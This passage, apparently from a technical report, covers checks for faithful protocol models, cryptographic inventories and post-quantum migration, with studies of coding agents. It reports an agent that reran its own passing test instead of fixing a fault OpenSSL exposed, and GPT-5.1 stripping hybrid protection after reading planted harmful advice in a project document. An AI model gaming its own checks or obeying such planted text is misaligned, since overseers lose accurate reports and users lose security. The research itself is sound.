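The system also proved three theorems about MEE-CBC, the construction older versions of TLS use with CBC mode. The confidentiality theorem covers an attacker who can request encryptions but not decryptions, so it doesn't rule out padding oracle attacks. Code can also contain mistakes that a proof doesn't cover, as the bugs in Cryspen's verified libraries showed.

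### Checks for faithfulness

Several checks can expose a formal model that doesn't match its protocol:

1. Confirm that an honest run can finish. In Tamarin, the user asks for at least one sequence in which Alice and Bob both finish and nobody's key has leaked. MASTA runs a check of this kind after adding each rule, which shows which rule broke the protocol.
2. Weaken the protocol and look for the known attack. With Bob's name removed from the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol, Tamarin should find Lowe's attack again. If it doesn't, the attacker may lack a key pair of their own.
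3. Give the attacker a secret that should matter. If the attacker has Alice's private key, they can read N₂, so a claim that it stays secret should fail.
4. Compare every message and check with the source. The description of KEMTLS, a variant of TLS, says that the server sends its certificate "in the same server-to-client flight" as its first message. A language model put the certificate's public key into that unencrypted message, although the certificate should travel separately and encrypted. A reviewer had to split the two.
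5. Keep the theorem and definitions fixed while an agent works on the proof. ShannonProver does this, so its agents can't succeed by weakening the claim.

No single check is enough. The faulty EDHOC model would probably pass the first check, because its one process can finish by itself. The second check should expose the problem, because removing the signature ought to allow an attack, but the model gives the attacker no chance to replace the message.

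Xiao and colleagues also lower the score if a proof has fewer steps than the expert's, since it may be trivial. But a short proof can be good. In *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) trained a search program, which was not a language model, to guide Tamarin, and it found shorter proofs than the experts' search rules did.

A different approach is to write the protocol only once. *AutoTam* (2026) describes a language for specifying each participant's behaviour. One tool both runs these specifications and translates them into Tamarin by fixed rules. If a language model wrote the specification, ordinary tests could catch some of its mistakes before the proof began, but someone would still have to choose the right security properties.

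## Listing a codebase's cryptography and moving it to post-quantum algorithms

A protocol's security proof holds only while the primitives it relies on remain secure. A large quantum computer would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026 have made replacing today's public-key algorithms more urgent. Attackers can also record traffic now and decrypt it once they have the means ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Many organisations don't know where they use these algorithms, and they need to find out before they can replace them.

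### What an inventory records

A cryptographic inventory lists every algorithm, key, certificate and protocol a system uses, and where it uses them. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) is an inventory in a format that programs can read. *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (Näther and Hirsch, 2026) sorts the contents into secret values such as private keys, structured files such as certificates, and the places where code or settings call an algorithm.

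Suppose a clinic's app sends lab results to a server over a home-made encrypted channel. The channel uses X25519, a common elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman. Its entry might look like this in CycloneDX, a standard CBOM format:

```json
{
  "type": "cryptographic-asset",
  "name": "X25519",
  "cryptoProperties": {
    "assetType": "algorithm",
    "algorithmProperties": {
      "primitive": "key-agree",
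      "classicalSecurityLevel": 128,
      "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 0
    }
  },
  "evidence": {
    "occurrences": [{ "location": "src/channel.go", "line": 88 }]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "clinic:purpose", "value": "session keys, lab results" },
    { "name": "clinic:secrecyYears", "value": "25" }
  ]
}
```

The quantum security level is 0 because a quantum computer would break X25519. A scanner can fill in everything except the last two properties, which the clinic added itself. The purpose matters because a program that encrypts with RSA needs ML-KEM, while one that signs with RSA needs ML-DSA.

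### What a scan can miss

A search for algorithm names finds line 88 but misses the hundred other files that call the clinic's own function, openChannel. It also misses a line that reserves 32 bytes for a key without naming an algorithm. Source scanners can't read a supplier's compiled library. CREBench showed that models can identify some ciphers in compiled programs, but not reliably.

Stored data is easy to overlook too. A backup may use AES, which quantum computers threaten much less than RSA, but protect the AES key with RSA. The clinic can decrypt that key and protect it with ML-KEM instead, but this doesn't protect copies that an attacker already has. Some devices also check their firmware with a public key built into a chip, and the NSA (2026) warns that such keys may be impossible to update after purchase.

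Sometimes a codebase's files don't show which servers will use post-quantum algorithms. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) describes a widely used set-up script for SSH servers that picks one of three algorithm lists, only one of them post-quantum, based on the software version it finds on the server when it runs.

### The order of the work

1. Find the cryptography and record it in the inventory.
2. Rank each use by how long its data must stay secret and how exposed it is.
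3. Replace key exchange, usually with a hybrid that runs the old and new algorithms together.
4. Replace signatures and certificates.
5. Test each change against software from another source.
6. Remove the old algorithm once nothing important needs it. Until then, connections can fall back to it.

Key exchange comes before signatures because traffic recorded now could be decrypted later by a quantum computer. If data must stay secret for x years and the migration takes y years, the last data sent under the old algorithm must stay secret until x + y years from now. The clinic's data must stay secret for 25 years and its migration takes two, so it needs protection until 2053. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office to US civilian agencies, says a quantum computer capable of breaking today's algorithms could arrive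 in the coming decade.

A forger who gets a quantum computer capable of breaking today's signatures in 2035 can't use it to log in to a session that ended in 2027. Moving most signatures to post-quantum algorithms can therefore wait, but signatures that devices must trust for many years need to move now.

| The clinic's use | What decides its rank | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 for lab results | 25 years of secrecy, sent over the internet | Add ML-KEM first |
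| RSA protecting backup keys | 25 years of secrecy, copies held off site | Protect the keys again with ML-KEM |
| ECDSA for pump firmware | Key fixed in hardware that lasts 15 years | Start buying replacements now |
| ECDSA for one-hour login tokens | No lasting secret | Replace before forgery becomes feasible |

This ranking assumes that quantum computers are the main threat. The December weakness reportedly affects some elliptic curves and can be exploited without a quantum computer, so attackers might be able to forge some signatures much sooner. An organisation that has scheduled all its signature work for the 2030s has reason to reconsider that schedule.

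### Why search and replace fails

The new algorithms need far more space:

| Algorithm | Public key, bytes | Reply or signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ECDSA with the curve P-256 | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |

(OMB gives ML-DSA signatures as about 1–2 KB, which is too low even for the smallest version.)

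Suppose the clinic's channel stores a public key's length in one byte, which can hold at most 255. If the code keeps only the lowest eight bits, a length of 1,184 becomes 1,184 − 4 · 256 = 160. The receiver then reads the first 160 bytes as the key and the other 1,024 as the next part of the message.

Post-quantum keys and signatures can also exceed size limits elsewhere. Browsers generally allow about 4,096 bytes in a cookie. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 4,412 characters in the usual text encoding, so a login token signed with it no longer fits. In TLS, a server that sends its own certificate and one intermediate certificate transmits at least two public keys and three signatures. Together these take up about 320 bytes with ECDSA and 9,884 with ML-DSA-44. Including an ML-KEM key also makes the browser's first message too large for a single network packet. When browsers began sending these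 larger messages, some servers failed because they were written to receive the whole message at once.

The function calls differ as well. With X25519, two people can publish their keys in advance, and each can compute the shared secret without a reply. With ML-KEM, one side uses the other's public key to create a shared secret and a ciphertext, then must send the ciphertext to the other side. If the old protocol has no message to carry it, someone has to redesign the protocol.

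### How well scanners and models build inventories

Näther and Hirsch's scanner uses fixed rules and no language model. On a test set with known answers, it had an F1 score of 0.75 for finding cryptographic assets. On ten real services, it scanned 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 assets, 52 of which were candidates for post-quantum migration. Näther and Hirsch checked those results against a list they had compiled by hand, which may be incomplete.

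Shaw (2026), in *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing*, added a language model to a simpler scanner. Text patterns search for 15 types of weak cryptography, and Claude then judges from the surrounding code whether each match is a real risk. Five open-source libraries produced 5,775 matches, and Shaw labelled 602 of them by hand:

| Label | Matches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable use in production code | 298 |
| Test or example code | 188 |
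| Harmless in context | 110 |
| Safe algorithm | 6 |

Shaw reports 72% precision, excluding test code. Just under half of all matches, including those in test code, were real. The reported recall is 100% by construction because Shaw looked for missed cases only among the pattern matches, so a wrapper such as openChannel would not count as a miss. The study therefore can't show whether a model finds more than a rule-based scanner.

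The tool also ranks its findings by properties of the algorithm, without accounting for how long an application's data must stay secret. It lists AES-128 as weakened because a quantum search would need about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. But those steps must run mostly in sequence, and NIST uses AES-128 to define its lowest level of post-quantum security. A team that works through such a list in order may work on AES when it needs that time to replace RSA.

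Models may be more useful for judging what a whole package does. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) combines several models to flag packages that contain cryptography, so a more detailed scan can start with those.

### Agents that rewrite the code

*Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (Alquwayfili, 2025; text last updated September 2026) is the most careful test of a migration. Agents had to switch a small Go file-signing program from RSA to ML-DSA-44. A written specification set the key format, the error codes and the context (a short label that the program must include in every signature). Forty checks then tested whether the program could exchange keys and signatures with OpenSSL in both directions, and whether it rejected altered files, wrong keys and wrong contexts.

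| Model | Attempts | Compiled | Verified its own signatures | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40 | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 131,072-token window | 40 | 38 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 32,768-token window | 40 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 40 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Twelve programs could verify their own signatures but failed checks against the specification. In two, Qwen3-Coder put raw key bytes into a file with a standard label. Each program's loader read the same raw bytes, so its test passed, but OpenSSL rejected the files because they lacked the standard structure. An agent that writes both the program and its tests can easily make the same mistake in both.

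In half of the attempts, the agent could also run a checker that explained each failure, but this did not raise any model's success rate. One agent learned that OpenSSL couldn't load its keys, read the documentation, reran its own passing test and did not fix the fault. The size of the context window mattered much more, as Qwen3.8's results show.

The two strongest models finished in three to seven minutes, with or without the checker. Four successes are too few to establish a success rate, since agents that succeed 60% of the time would pass all four trials about 13% of the time. The task also involved only one small program, with no old clients to support. Alquwayfili notes that Strauss and colleagues had difficulty with dependencies and changes that spanned several files when they explored model-assisted migration of Android apps.

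### Losing the hybrid without an error

A hybrid key exchange runs X25519 and ML-KEM and derives the session key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. This is useful when researchers are finding new attacks on both elliptic curves and lattices. OMB allows hybrids but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

If someone removes the post-quantum half, nothing visibly breaks. The server starts, the tests pass and clients connect using X25519 alone. Han calls this a non-failing security regression, and shows that a configuration can name a post-quantum algorithm that its visitors never get:

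- Two websites share an address on nginx, and only the second one's settings include the hybrid. As with TLS versions, nginx applies the default site's settings to both.
- A server offers ML-KEM on its own, without X25519. None of 33 simulated clients negotiated it, and those that preferred a hybrid fell back to the old exchange.
- An administrator moves the hybrid down one place in a list. The name is still there, but a standard client now gets the old algorithm.

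A CBOM can't reveal such failures because it describes the server, while the outcome also depends on the client. Han compared checks on six regressions. Reading the configuration file caught two, printing the server's effective settings caught four, and making real connections caught all six. SSH clients differ in which family of post-quantum algorithms they support, so even a real connection test can miss a loss if it uses only one client. A team should test with clients from each family and log what real connections negotiate.

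Agents can cause this loss too. Han gave GPT-5.1 configuration tasks alongside a project document containing plausible but harmful compatibility advice. The model removed the hybrid in all 40 runs, compared with none of 40 when the document was neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 did not remove it in any of 30 runs. Stating the security policy explicitly in the prompt cut GPT-5.1's removals to none in 40 runs. These models are no longer the newest, but the server would accept the same edit from any agent or person.

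Cryptographic agility is the ability to switch algorithms with little disruption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as the real measure of readiness, and OMB tells agencies to choose algorithms in configuration files so that administrators can change them without new software. But this design also lets a one-line edit remove post-quantum protection, so an agile system needs a list of algorithms it may never drop and a test that enforces the list.

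### The timetable in December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It told them to inventory their cryptographic dependencies, assess the risk, then triage and implement. It wants buyers to prioritize post-quantum firmware signatures and choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for later algorithms. The announcement sets no new deadline but adds urgency to existing ones, which the NSA (2026) had restated on 1 October.

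Civilian agencies follow OMB's plan. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, NIST's schedule deprecates quantum-vulnerable algorithms of 112-bit strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA, in 2031, though federal systems may still use them while migrating. After 2035, the schedule disallows all quantum-vulnerable algorithms, including stronger ones.

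Companies are moving faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. The dates below for Chrome, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt come from *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a report in The Hacker News.

| Date | Who | What changes |
|---|---|---|
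| From 2027 | US national security systems | New commercial systems must be able to support post-quantum algorithms |
| Early February 2027 | Let's Encrypt (reported) | Aims to offer post-quantum certificates |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome (reported) | Stops trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems, critical ones earlier |
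| 2027 | Cloudflare (reported) | Full post-quantum target, previously 2029 |
| 2028–2030 | US civilian agencies | Replace key exchange in priority systems |
| 2 January 2030 | US civilian agencies | Must support TLS 1.3, which hybrid key exchange needs |
| 2030 | US national security systems | Phase out older systems that can't support the new algorithms |
| 2031 | US civilian agencies | Replace signatures in priority systems |
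| 2035 | US civilian agencies | Finish the remaining systems |

Chrome's date could affect a website that has no P-256 key of its own, because the rule applies to the keys of the authorities that issued its certificate, so an inventory has to cover the whole certificate chain. For key exchange, Chrome and Mozilla reportedly recommend that server operators turn on the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 now.

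### Using models to meet shorter deadlines

Suppose a company has 400 places to change and each takes an expert two days. Four experts working 20 days a month would need ten months and miss a June 2027 target. If agents draft the changes and an expert spends half a day reviewing each one, the work takes two and a half months. All of that time is review, so a company under pressure will be tempted to cut the reviews short.

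Alquwayfili's results suggest that a team can save time more safely by first building tests that check its code against a second implementation. The smaller models wrote 52 programs that could verify their own signatures, and the external checks found faults in 12 of them. The team can run such tests on every change and leave its experts to review what the tests don't cover. The tests should include files and messages from before the migration, because old data has to remain readable.

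Several decisions still need a person with the authority to make them. An agent can find the clinic's retention policy, but the clinic has to decide how long a leaked lab result could harm a patient. It also has to decide when to cut off phones that can't run the new app, and whether to replace a working pump because of the key in its chip. Choosing a signature algorithm also takes judgement. SLH-DSA is based on hash functions, so new attacks on lattices would not affect it, but its signatures are far larger than those of ML-DSA, which is based on lattices. A person should also approve any change that removes an algorithm or permits a fallback, even if the agent's explanation makes the change look routine.

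Companies that plan to depend on a model for this work should check that it won't refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA is also considering limits on how commercial users can search for weaknesses in algorithms. Listing and replacing algorithms requires no new attack, but a broad safeguard could still block some of the tests. A rule-based scanner and an ordinary test suite would keep working if the model refused.
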